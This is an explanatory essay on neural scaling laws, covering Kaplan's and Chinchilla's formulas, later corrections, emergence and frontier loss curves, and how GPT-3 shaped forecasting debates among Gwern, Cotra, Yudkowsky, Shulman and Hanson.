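A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data or its compute. Researchers find one by fitting a curve to the results of many training runs. These laws supply the figures that Sutton's essay lacks, at least for neural networks. The curves stay smooth over very wide ranges, so many people took them as strong evidence that compute sets the pace of AI progress. But each law describes one way of building and training a model. The best-known law changed in 2022, when DeepMind researchers found a better way to divide the same compute between model size and data.

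### How researchers make a scaling law

Scaling laws for language models predict the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, the negative natural logarithm of p, measured in nats. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 has a loss of 0, and one that gave it a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Researchers average the loss over text that the model has not trained on. An average of 2 nats is about the loss from guessing among seven equally likely tokens.

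To find a scaling law, researchers train many fairly small models of different sizes on different amounts of text and record the final loss of each. They plot the losses on logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies a quantity by the same factor. If the points fall near a straight line, the loss follows a power law, meaning it is proportional to 1/C^α, where C is compute (or model size, or data) and α is the exponent. Ten times more compute then multiplies the loss by 10^−α, whatever the starting point. The researchers measure the slope and extend the line to predict the loss at a larger compute budget. This takes far less compute than training the large model, but the prediction fails if the true curve bends beyond the last measured point.

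### Learning curves at Baidu

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu carried out the first large survey of this kind, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). It covered leading models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The researchers cut each training set into portions, each about twice as large as the last, and searched for the model size that worked best on each portion. The experiments used roughly 50 years of GPU time.

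In all four fields the error fell as a power law in the amount of data. The exponents mostly lay between 0.07 and 0.35, while existing theory had predicted 0.5 or 1. Language modelling improved most slowly. Models that predict whole words had an exponent of about 0.066, so doubling the data cut their loss by only 4 or 5 percent. With very little data the models did no better than guessing. The researchers expected every curve to flatten eventually at an error that no amount of data could remove, but they reached that floor only in toy problems.

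The Baidu group was already considering whether ideas or resources limit progress. They wrote that advances in model design "often depend on unreliable epiphany", so they recommended larger datasets and more computation as a lower-risk complement. But their evidence was about data, and they did not fit a law for compute. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) came closer to a compute law by predicting error from model size and dataset size together.

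### The 2020 laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, made scaling laws famous with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. The models ranged from 768 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 1.5 billion, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. The group fitted a separate power law for each factor, assuming that nothing else limited the model's performance.

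| What limits the model | Exponent | Effect of ten times more |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.076 | Loss falls by 16% |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | Loss falls by 20% |
| Compute, divided in the best way | 0.050 | Loss falls by 11% |

The last row follows from 10^−0.05, which is about 0.89. A model with a loss of 3.0 nats would reach about 2.67 with ten times the compute and 2.38 with a hundred times. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. The returns are therefore dependable but diminish steeply, so steady progress requires compute to keep multiplying.

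Kaplan and colleagues also found that varying the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. For transformers, this is good evidence that computing power sets the pace of progress, because it means that many design choices hardly matter compared with scale.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" had the most influence through its advice on how to divide compute between model size and data. It reported that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27, where C is compute, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on less than twice as much text. The paper stated, "Big models may be more important than big data." Developers followed this advice for the next two years. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing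 NLG 530 billion, yet all three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues also warned in the 2020 paper that their scaling laws conflict at a budget of around 10^24 FLOP, where the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for so little text. They concluded that the laws must break down at or before that point, though they thought their estimate of it could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP was already close to that estimate.

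### Chinchilla and the formula with a floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how large a model should be when its compute budget is fixed. At DeepMind they trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the answer in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. They fixed nine compute budgets and tried many model sizes at each, which produced a valley in the loss with the best size at the bottom. Finally they fitted one formula to all the results:

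L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. The researchers fitted the constants and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

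Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about six operations per parameter per token, so total compute is C ≈ 6ND. Two of the six are the multiplication and addition that use each parameter to make a prediction, and the other four go to calculating how to adjust it.

With C fixed, a larger model has to train on less text, since D = C/(6N). Putting this into the formula leaves N as the only unknown, and setting the derivative of the loss with respect to N to zero gives the condition for the best size:

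αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, making the model 1 percent larger lowers the size penalty by exactly as much as giving up 1 percent of the data raises the data penalty. Solving the condition together with C = 6ND gives

N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

If α and β are equal, both powers of C are one half, and a developer with a hundred times the compute should use ten times the parameters and ten times the data. The three methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, all far below the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues found. By the new estimate, a model as large as GPT-3 needed about 3.7 trillion training tokens, more than twelve times the number used to train GPT-3.

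### Gopher and Chinchilla at equal compute

DeepMind tested the new rule by training a model called Chinchilla on Gopher's budget, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The published constants give these predictions:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
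| Floor (E) | 1.693 | 1.693 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.053 | 0.085 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.221 | 0.142 |
| Predicted loss | 1.97 | 1.92 |

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss a little relative to Gopher's, but its larger training set lowers the loss by more than twice as much. By the 6ND approximation, Chinchilla also used somewhat more compute than Gopher, but that accounts for only a small part of the difference in loss.

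As Hoffmann and colleagues had hoped, Chinchilla outperformed Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6 percent right and Gopher 60.0 percent, with Chinchilla doing better in 51 subjects and worse in four. A group of forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4 percent by June 2023, more than a year later. Chinchilla also took much less compute to run because it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

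The comparison tests more than the rule, because Chinchilla also used a newer optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and stored the parameters more precisely. In a smaller experiment, these changes alone improved on Gopher's setup. A cleaner test compared two models of similar shape at 10^21 FLOP. The model sized by the new rule, with 2.8 billion parameters, performed better than the one sized by the old rule, with 4.7 billion.

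Kaplan's laws described how error fell with compute when developers divided that compute between model size and training data in a certain way, and DeepMind got better results from the same compute by dividing it differently. People who think insight limits progress can fairly count this as a gain from an idea. But the idea came only 26 months after the laws it replaced, and finding it took more than 400 training runs, so it is a poor example of a field that has spare compute and is waiting for a rare insight.

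### Why the first rule was wrong

It took two more years to work out why the studies had disagreed. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a short warmup and then lower it gradually. The 2020 study had used one schedule, meant for about 130 billion tokens, for all its runs. Losses measured partway through the schedule come out too high, because the learning rate has not yet come down.

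Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this by reproducing the mistake and then removing its possible causes one at a time. They analysed more than 900 training runs of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. On a dataset similar to the one used in 2020, the exponent for the best model size fell as follows:

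| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 setup | 0.86 |
| Counting the compute of the network's last layer | 0.70 |
| Shortening the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Matching the fall in learning rate to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, with a constant learning rate after warmup | 0.52 |

The starting figure is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' own exponent was 0.88 before they adjusted it for using the same batch size (the amount of text per training step) in every run. Correcting the schedule that DeepMind had blamed changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the final setup reached Chinchilla's result without that correction.

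Leaving the last layer out of the compute count had the largest effect. This layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for each of tens of thousands of tokens. It accounts for about 10 percent of the compute in the larger models but about 90 percent in the smallest. Omitting it therefore understated compute far more for the small models than for the large ones, which made the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it did. The warmup also distorted the results for the small models, because it lasted longer than some of them should have trained in total.

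Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly with algebra. They pointed to the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary, which the 2020 study had left out of its parameter counts. In a model with about 20 million parameters, embeddings can be half the total. They used Chinchilla's formula to calculate the curves for twenty models of the sizes used in 2020, removed the embeddings and fitted a new power law, which had an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without them.

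Both teams blamed the way the 2020 study counted, though in the experiments by Porian and colleagues the counting explained slightly less than half of the gap. Their corrections lowered the loss a lot for small models and hardly at all for larger ones. The original error therefore didn't show up in the experiments, but it became expensive when people applied the result to larger models. According to Pearce and Song, the true relationship in the range studied in 2020 looked like a power law but wasn't one once the embeddings were left out.

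They also explained why the two studies reported such different exponents for the loss itself. The 2020 law has no floor, so it needs a smaller exponent to fit the same points. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives an exponent of 0.178, which applies only to the part of the loss above the floor, E.

### The error in Chinchilla's own fit

The constants in Chinchilla's formula also needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered it from a chart in DeepMind's paper. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its dot, and its loss from the dot's colour. When they fitted the same formula to 240 of these points, they got different values: E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37.

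DeepMind's published range for the exponent of model size, 0.454 to 0.455, was suspiciously narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, and that DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. One of the lead researchers on the DeepMind paper then confirmed that the fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, so it stopped before it had found the best values. DeepMind had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the data penalty by about 13 percent for a typical dataset.

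The published constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla used 20, as DeepMind's two other methods recommended, and the corrected formula agrees with those methods. The advice to grow model size and data together therefore still holds. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in various ways and confirmed the advice again.

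The corrected constants, however, change the predicted losses in the worked example to 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, which shrinks Chinchilla's advantage by almost half. Although the new formula and the 2020 law fit similar data at small scale, the new formula predicts a much lower return on extra compute at Chinchilla's scale. Ten times Chinchilla's compute, split optimally between model size and training data, would remove about a third of the loss above the floor. But the floor makes up most of Chinchilla's loss, so the total would fall by less than 3 percent, compared with 11 percent under the 2020 law.

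### What the laws leave out

All these laws describe what happens when developers use the same methods with more resources. The models in DeepMind's 400 runs were all transformers, trained similarly on similar text. The fitted constants can't be used to predict when a better family of methods will turn up or who will find it. The curves also have no accepted explanation. Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they lacked a solid theory for any of their laws, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still listed the reason for the power law as an open problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local description of experiments, since different conditions can produce different slopes.

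The usual formula also assumes an adequate supply of data. DeepMind trained all its models on less than one full pass through its text, and it projected that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens. Developers who run short have to repeat text or use worse text. *InfoLaw* (2026) tested this with mixed-quality and repeated data, using results from models of up to 1.2 billion parameters to predict the loss of models with up to 7 billion. The traditional law predicted too low a loss at high compute. The new law was more accurate because it accounts for the quality of the data and how often it is repeated.

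The laws also don't include time, so a forecast requires a separate estimate of how fast compute will grow. If the compute behind leading models rises fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, loss falls by about 8 percent a year under the 2020 law. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, the remaining loss above the floor falls by about a quarter each year. If investors lost interest and budgets stopped growing, the same laws would predict slow progress. The laws therefore support the first half of the compute-paced view, that more compute reliably produces better models, but they don't explain the growth of compute, which depends on chips and money.

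Researchers still disagree about how far the curves can be reliably extended. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that scaling laws appear even in models with a few million parameters if they are tuned rigorously, but advised care in extrapolating. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla runs with up to 4 billion parameters and tried to predict the 24 larger ones. Choosing models at the higher compute budgets by extending a simple power law gave losses about 0.04 nats worse than the best available run. That is small next to a total loss of about 2, but larger than the advantage the corrected formula gives Chinchilla over Gopher. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the 2020 and 2022 formulas. In one test of predictions far from the fitted data, its error was about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's, but in another the two errors were nearly equal.

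### From loss to ability

People care about what a model can do, and it is hard to tell from a loss of 1.92 whether a model can write a working program. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They also suggested that the distance from the floor might be a more meaningful measure than the total loss, and that even a small reduction in that distance could greatly improve quality. The Chinchilla result fits this, since a difference in loss of a few hundredths of a nat accompanied a difference of 7.6 percentage points on MMLU.

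In 2022 Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, a definition that *Emergence* (2025) quotes. Such jumps would make scaling laws much less useful for forecasting abilities, because small models' scores on a task would not help predict when larger models could do it.

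Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the tasks. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 60 percent of the time will answer correctly 0.6 percent of the time. At 80 percent per token, that rises to 11 percent, and at 95 percent, to 60 percent. Steady improvement on each token therefore looks like a sudden jump on the test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many of the jumps become smooth curves when researchers use a measure that gives partial credit.

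This seems to account for much of the original evidence, but probably not all of it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites Du and colleagues' finding that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a certain level, and that this threshold remains when performance is measured continuously. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes another explanation, that larger models simply get better at learning from examples in the prompt and at following instructions. The dispute is still open. Even without any true jumps, performance on a given task is harder to predict than loss, because performance on some tasks gets worse with scale, or gets worse before it improves, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes.

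### Loss at the leading companies in 2026

Companies rarely publish the loss of their best models, but two did so in late 2026. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's figures from GPT-3.5 onward in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that progress in training better predictors of data is the key to understanding AI's progress. OpenAI measures the loss on private computer code kept out of training, and it was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss had fallen to about 0.76 when models began to solve open problems in mathematics.

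Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his own company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). It shows that the loss of Anthropic's models has also kept falling, and Kaplan writes that loss is still useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Each company tests its models on its own code, so only the slopes of the curves can be compared.

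These curves are the best public evidence that pretraining has kept improving at the frontier. They are weaker evidence that the old scaling laws still hold, because they plot loss against time, and over time developers improve their methods as well as adding compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter at the AI evaluation group METR who preferred loss over compute as a measure because loss reflects both kinds of improvement, and much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. For the same reason, a falling curve can't show how much of the progress came from compute.

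Kaplan's figures also show that pretraining loss can be a poor guide to a model's ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, yet scores 137 to o3's 149, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140. Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model gains from later reinforcement learning, so even a law that predicted this loss perfectly would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

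## What GPT-3 showed and how positions moved

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3 in May 2020. It had nearly the same design as GPT-2, released the year before, but it was more than a hundred times larger and could do many tasks that nobody had trained it to do. Some people who had doubted that more compute would be enough changed their minds. Others, including Yudkowsky, saw much less reason to change theirs. These reactions are easier to judge if we treat GPT-3 as an experiment in which OpenAI held some things fixed and changed others.

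### One design at eight sizes

For GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept GPT-2's architecture, its way of splitting text into tokens and its single training task, predicting the next token. A transformer uses earlier tokens to make each prediction, and the one change they report to the network is that alternate layers of GPT-3 use only some of those tokens, which saves computation.

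GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, while GPT-3 had 175 billion and was trained on 570 gigabytes, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), an account of a workshop held after GPT-3's release. GPT-3 processed 300 billion tokens in training. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, gives its training compute as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, meaning 3,640 days on a machine that performs one petaFLOP every second. That is about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which matches the result of the 6ND rule. The fastest supercomputer of 2008, which had only just reached one petaFLOP a second, would have needed ten years to train GPT-3. But GPT-3 took only about twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over in 2017 without calculating its compute.

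OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions, starting at 125 million parameters, on the same mixture of text and for the same 300 billion tokens. Compute therefore rises 1,400-fold from the smallest model to GPT-3. Comparing these eight models is a much cleaner experiment than comparing GPT-3 with GPT-2, whose training data differed a good deal.

### Few-shot learning

Before GPT-3, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples. In few-shot learning, the user instead puts a few examples in the prompt, and the model's parameters do not change.

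In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 had to recover words that had a random punctuation mark or space between the letters. The prompt listed a hundred of these, each followed by the clean word, and ended with a new one, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", for which the correct answer was "succession". GPT-3 got about 67 percent right after a hundred examples, 45 percent after one and 8 percent with only an instruction. Few pages on the internet can contain this exercise, so the model seems to have learned the task from the prompt, though Brown and colleagues could not rule out that its training data included something similar.

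GPT-2 could already do a little of this. Without fine-tuning, it had correctly answered 4 percent of Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and GPT-3 answered 30 percent when given examples. On TriviaQA, a similar set, GPT-3 scored 71 percent and beat the best fine-tuned system, which could also look things up in 21 million documents. The table shows how much size mattered on some other tests.

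| Test | Smaller models | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the last word of a passage | Already above the previous record of 68% at 2.7 billion parameters | 86% |
| Adding two three-digit numbers | Under 10% at 13 billion parameters | 80% |
| People telling its short news stories from real ones (guessing gives 50%) | 76% at 125 million parameters, 55% at 13 billion | 52% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another, on deliberately hard examples | About 33%, the same as guessing | Almost halfway from guessing to the best system |
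| Restoring a word spelled backwards | Failure at every size | 0.4% |

GPT-3's arithmetic results attracted particular attention. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit addition problems and found only 17 of them, and GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one. Both findings suggest that it was calculating, if imperfectly. The jump in accuracy from under 10 to 80 percent is probably partly due to all-or-nothing scoring.

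Size helped much less on other tests. When GPT-3 had to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49 percent, no better than chance, and rewording the prompt did not help. It beat the previous record on a set of questions about everyday physics, but scores rose only slowly with size. It got 47 percent on reading questions from high-school English exams, where the best fine-tuned system got 90. Reversed words may have been hard because the model receives tokens that average about 0.7 of a word each, rather than separate letters.

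On SuperGLUE, a group of eight language tests, GPT-3 averaged 71.8, while the best fine-tuned systems averaged 89.0. Google's T5, with 11 billion parameters, still led on tests where GPT-3 did well. On these tests, a better way of using examples helped more than having sixteen times as many parameters.

### What the experiment could separate

GPT-3 was strong evidence that more compute keeps improving a fixed method. The loss of OpenAI's models followed a power law, with only small deviations, over two more orders of magnitude of compute than Kaplan and colleagues had covered. Doubling a model's size had brought only small gains on the last-word test, and about five weeks before GPT-3, critics cited those gains to argue that far larger machines and datasets were "not the path forward". GPT-3 raised the record on that test by 18 percentage points.

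Nobody wrote GPT-3 a procedure for addition or for cleaning up garbled words, and participants at the workshop found it remarkable that such skills had come merely from a larger model and more text. OpenAI expected something like this, since it built GPT-3 to test whether learning from examples in the prompt would improve with size. But Gwern knew of no one who had predicted, with numbers, which abilities would appear and when.

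The experiment was much weaker as a comparison of compute with ideas. All eight models were transformers, a design that Google researchers had introduced in 2017. OpenAI did not train an older kind of network with the same compute, so the experiment could not show how much the transformer contributed. Gwern thought that recurrent networks, the previous standard for text, would probably have worked too, but with much more compute. If he was right, the transformer saved compute but was not indispensable; otherwise, OpenAI's results depended on an idea that was only three years old.

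Better data and engineering also contributed to the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed web text, kept the part that most resembled good writing, removed near-duplicates and repeated Wikipedia about three times. It had to split the largest model across many chips to fit it in memory. One workshop participant compared the work to running a large particle accelerator because both need many kinds of expertise. Compute also limited this work, since OpenAI discovered that a bug had left some test questions in the training text but could not afford to train the model again.

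### Gwern's scaling hypothesis

Gwern wrote the best-known argument for taking GPT-3 as a turning point. His strong scaling hypothesis holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. Under the weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind, researchers still have to invent the parts of a mind one by one, and compute mainly helps them search for the right algorithms.

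He explained how predicting text might lead to intelligence by describing what a model learns as its loss, measured in bits per character, falls. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common lowers it to about 5, and by about 2 the model's sentences have begun to make sense. People score roughly 0.7. Most of the early gains come from spelling and common phrases. Always choosing the right pronoun, instead of guessing between "he" and "she", lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. A model must therefore learn logic, cause and effect, and other people's motives during the last small drop in loss, so one that predicted text as well as a person would have to understand nearly everything a person understands.

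Gwern admitted that this argument had never convinced him by itself, because a model might need more text than exists, or might use up its capacity memorising facts and never reach the hard part. He had been sceptical of people who forecast AI from hardware since 2004, when he first read about the subject. He had expected the curves to bend before 100 billion parameters, and he changed his mind when GPT-3 showed that they had not. "We built the compute, and the algorithms did come," he wrote, which is close to a definition of the compute-paced view.

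One of his calculations made the case look stronger than it was. He wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second is in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the fall was only about a quarter. He then used a power law with no floor to predict that a future model with a thousand times more compute would reach 1.24. The corrected Chinchilla formula, which was fitted to different text, gives a loss of about 2.0 for a model like GPT-3 and a floor of 1.82. By that formula, adding compute would lower the loss by less than a tenth, however much was added.

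Gwern's practical forecasts did better. He expected developers to go 100 to 1,000 times beyond GPT-3, and thought that models with trillions of parameters would be useful and affordable, at perhaps 10 to 100 million dollars each. He wrongly thought an arms race was unlikely, because Google and DeepMind had the machines, money and people but did not believe in scaling. In his follow-up essay, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he described large models from Google, DeepMind and Facebook, and complained that researchers who had called GPT-3 disappointing now called its success obvious. He also predicted that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to such models. He later called this his most important mistake, since ChatGPT's success pushed them into doing so.

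Not everyone drew Gwern's conclusion. The post *larger language models may disappoint you* forecast that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. It predicted that they would get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but that little would come of it. That forecast looks badly wrong now that language models solve open problems in mathematics. It failed partly because developers have since added reinforcement learning to pretraining, and not only because models got larger.

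### Cotra's forecast and Yudkowsky's objection

A few months after GPT-3, Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, based a forecast on the view that computing power sets the pace of AI progress. She estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to *Biological Anchors*, which summarises her report, she gave a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

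Cotra first estimated how much compute the training would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody knows this figure, so she used several reference points from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, or all the computation evolution performed in producing brains. She spread her probability over the resulting range of many orders of magnitude. Then she projected how fast chips would get cheaper, budgets would grow, and better algorithms would reduce the compute needed.

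Suppose, as a made-up example, that the training would take 10^30 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is about three million times GPT-3's compute, or between 21 and 22 doublings. If affordable compute doubles every year, the wait is about 22 years. If better algorithms also halve the requirement every three years, the wait drops to about 16. A forecast like this treats new ideas as a steady reduction in the compute required.

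*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* projects the benchmark scores of the eight GPT-3 models to larger models. Its best estimate is that scores would approach their ceiling at about the model size in the middle of Cotra's range. This gave her median some support, but scoring near the ceiling on benchmarks is a much smaller achievement than causing an industrial revolution.

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that the brain's computation is only what one design needed, and that an AI built another way would use compute so differently that the figure can't usefully limit estimates of when AI will arrive. Moravec had already tried the same approach in the 1980s. Researchers need less compute as they learn more, but Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect that need to fall at a steady rate, since the decisive change might be a new kind of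 method. He also expected AI sooner than Cotra did. He had once offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on the world ending by 2030, though not entirely seriously.

His objection to the biological figures is strong, because a range wide enough to include both a childhood and the history of evolution mostly shows how little anyone knows. He was less persuasive against forecasting from compute at all, because he offered no alternative that anyone could check. If transformative AI arrives long before 2052, that alone won't show that he was right about the importance of ideas, because Cotra's date would also be too late if companies spent more than she had assumed.

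### The exchanges of 2021

In the autumn of 2021 Yudkowsky debated the subject online with Cotra, Carl Shulman, Richard Ngo of OpenAI and Paul Christiano, who had previously worked there. In 2010 Shulman had helped explain why cheap hardware might not lead to AI, but he now presented much of the argument for forecasting from compute.

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued from chimpanzees that better brain software matters far more than bigger brains. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, the transcript of their conversation, Shulman pointed to evidence of a change in hardware. A rodent brain must be about 40 times as heavy to have ten times as many neurons, but a primate brain only about 13 times as heavy, so primates can pack in far more neurons. An elephant's cortex weighs twice as much as a human's but has a third of the neurons. Among people, brain volume correlates with measured cognitive ability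 at 0.3 to 0.4, which leaves most of the variation to other causes. Shulman leaned towards the view that size and experience explain most of what brains can do, as they seem to in machine learning, but said the evidence did not settle it.

Yudkowsky's account of evolution had also shifted. As Cotra summarised it, he no longer thought a giant algorithmic innovation separated chimpanzees from humans. He placed the important innovation much earlier, somewhere between dinosaurs and certain birds or primates, and thought it had let those lineages benefit more from larger brains. Cotra asked why, if evolution needed one design that scaled, the equivalent couldn't be neural networks or backpropagation, which were already decades old. She added that if Yudkowsky would count something like the transformer, past software trends already included such inventions, so extending the trends allowed for more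 of them. This is probably the best answer to his complaint about steady discounts, provided that future inventions are no larger than past ones.

Shulman also argued from measured progress. Hardware had improved quite smoothly, and so had software wherever there was a good measure, such as ratings in games or loss on a fixed test. Software had contributed about as much as hardware, and he knew of no case where it had delivered ten years' gains in one year. Even AlphaGo looked less surprising to him once he counted how much more DeepMind had spent on Go than anyone before, which was partly why he had bet on it to beat Lee Sedol.

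Yudkowsky asked what his view was being contrasted with. Shulman answered with a result that would count in Yudkowsky's favour, in which one group's discovery sharply reduced loss on programming or competition mathematics, with a much bigger effect than the transformer had. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more likely on his view than on Christiano's, but he did not predict it for the next three years and did not think it would take anything much bigger than a transformer. Shulman predicted that the use of AI chips would keep growing enormously. It has, but Yudkowsky had also found that plausible, so this does not count against him. Rohin Shah, another participant, suspected that the two sides agreed on nearly everything observable until shortly before the end.

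Christiano thought GPT-3 fitted his expectations of gradual progress far better than it fitted Yudkowsky's expectations. Gwern objected that only the loss was smooth, and that hundreds of small breakthroughs could average out into a smooth curve while individual skills arrived abruptly. Yudkowsky told Ngo that GPT-3 counted against Hanson, who had not expected such a simple system to handle so many subjects. Yudkowsky also attributed the field's heavy use of compute to the limits of its researchers.

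### Scoring the old debate in 2023

In June 2023 the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn graded the original debate in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. To avoid picking flattering quotations, 1a3orn used only the book that collects the posts from 2008 to 2013, and graded only predictions on which strong evidence had since come in. 1a3orn asked whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's readers would have been more surprised by what happened.

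1a3orn sided firmly with Yudkowsky on Cyc, the hand-typed collection of common-sense facts that Hanson had admired, because modern AI did not need it. Yudkowsky also did a little better for expecting AI before brain emulations. Hanson won for predicting that AI developers would settle on similar designs and share improvements, since nearly everyone now used transformers. He also won on compute, because the compute used in large training runs had doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020 and nearly every advance had depended on it. That would have astonished anyone who believed a 2008 desktop computer was enough. 1a3orn left other questions open, such as how much AI needs the knowledge people have accumulated, and concluded that Hanson had done slightly better overall.

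Many readers disagreed, mostly about what the two men had predicted. One argued that Hanson liked Cyc because he thought every skill would need its own engineering, which implied that deep learning could not work. This argument has considerable merit, because Hanson had expected programs to be able to use Cyc's database before they could use ordinary human writing, and GPT-3 used human writing without using Cyc. 1a3orn replied that the ruling on Cyc already counted this mistake against Hanson.

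Yudkowsky later recalled arguing against Hanson that humans have a visual cortex but no special cortex for designing cars, which would suggest that general designs can do a lot. 1a3orn also searched the book for "car" and "cortex" and found no such argument.

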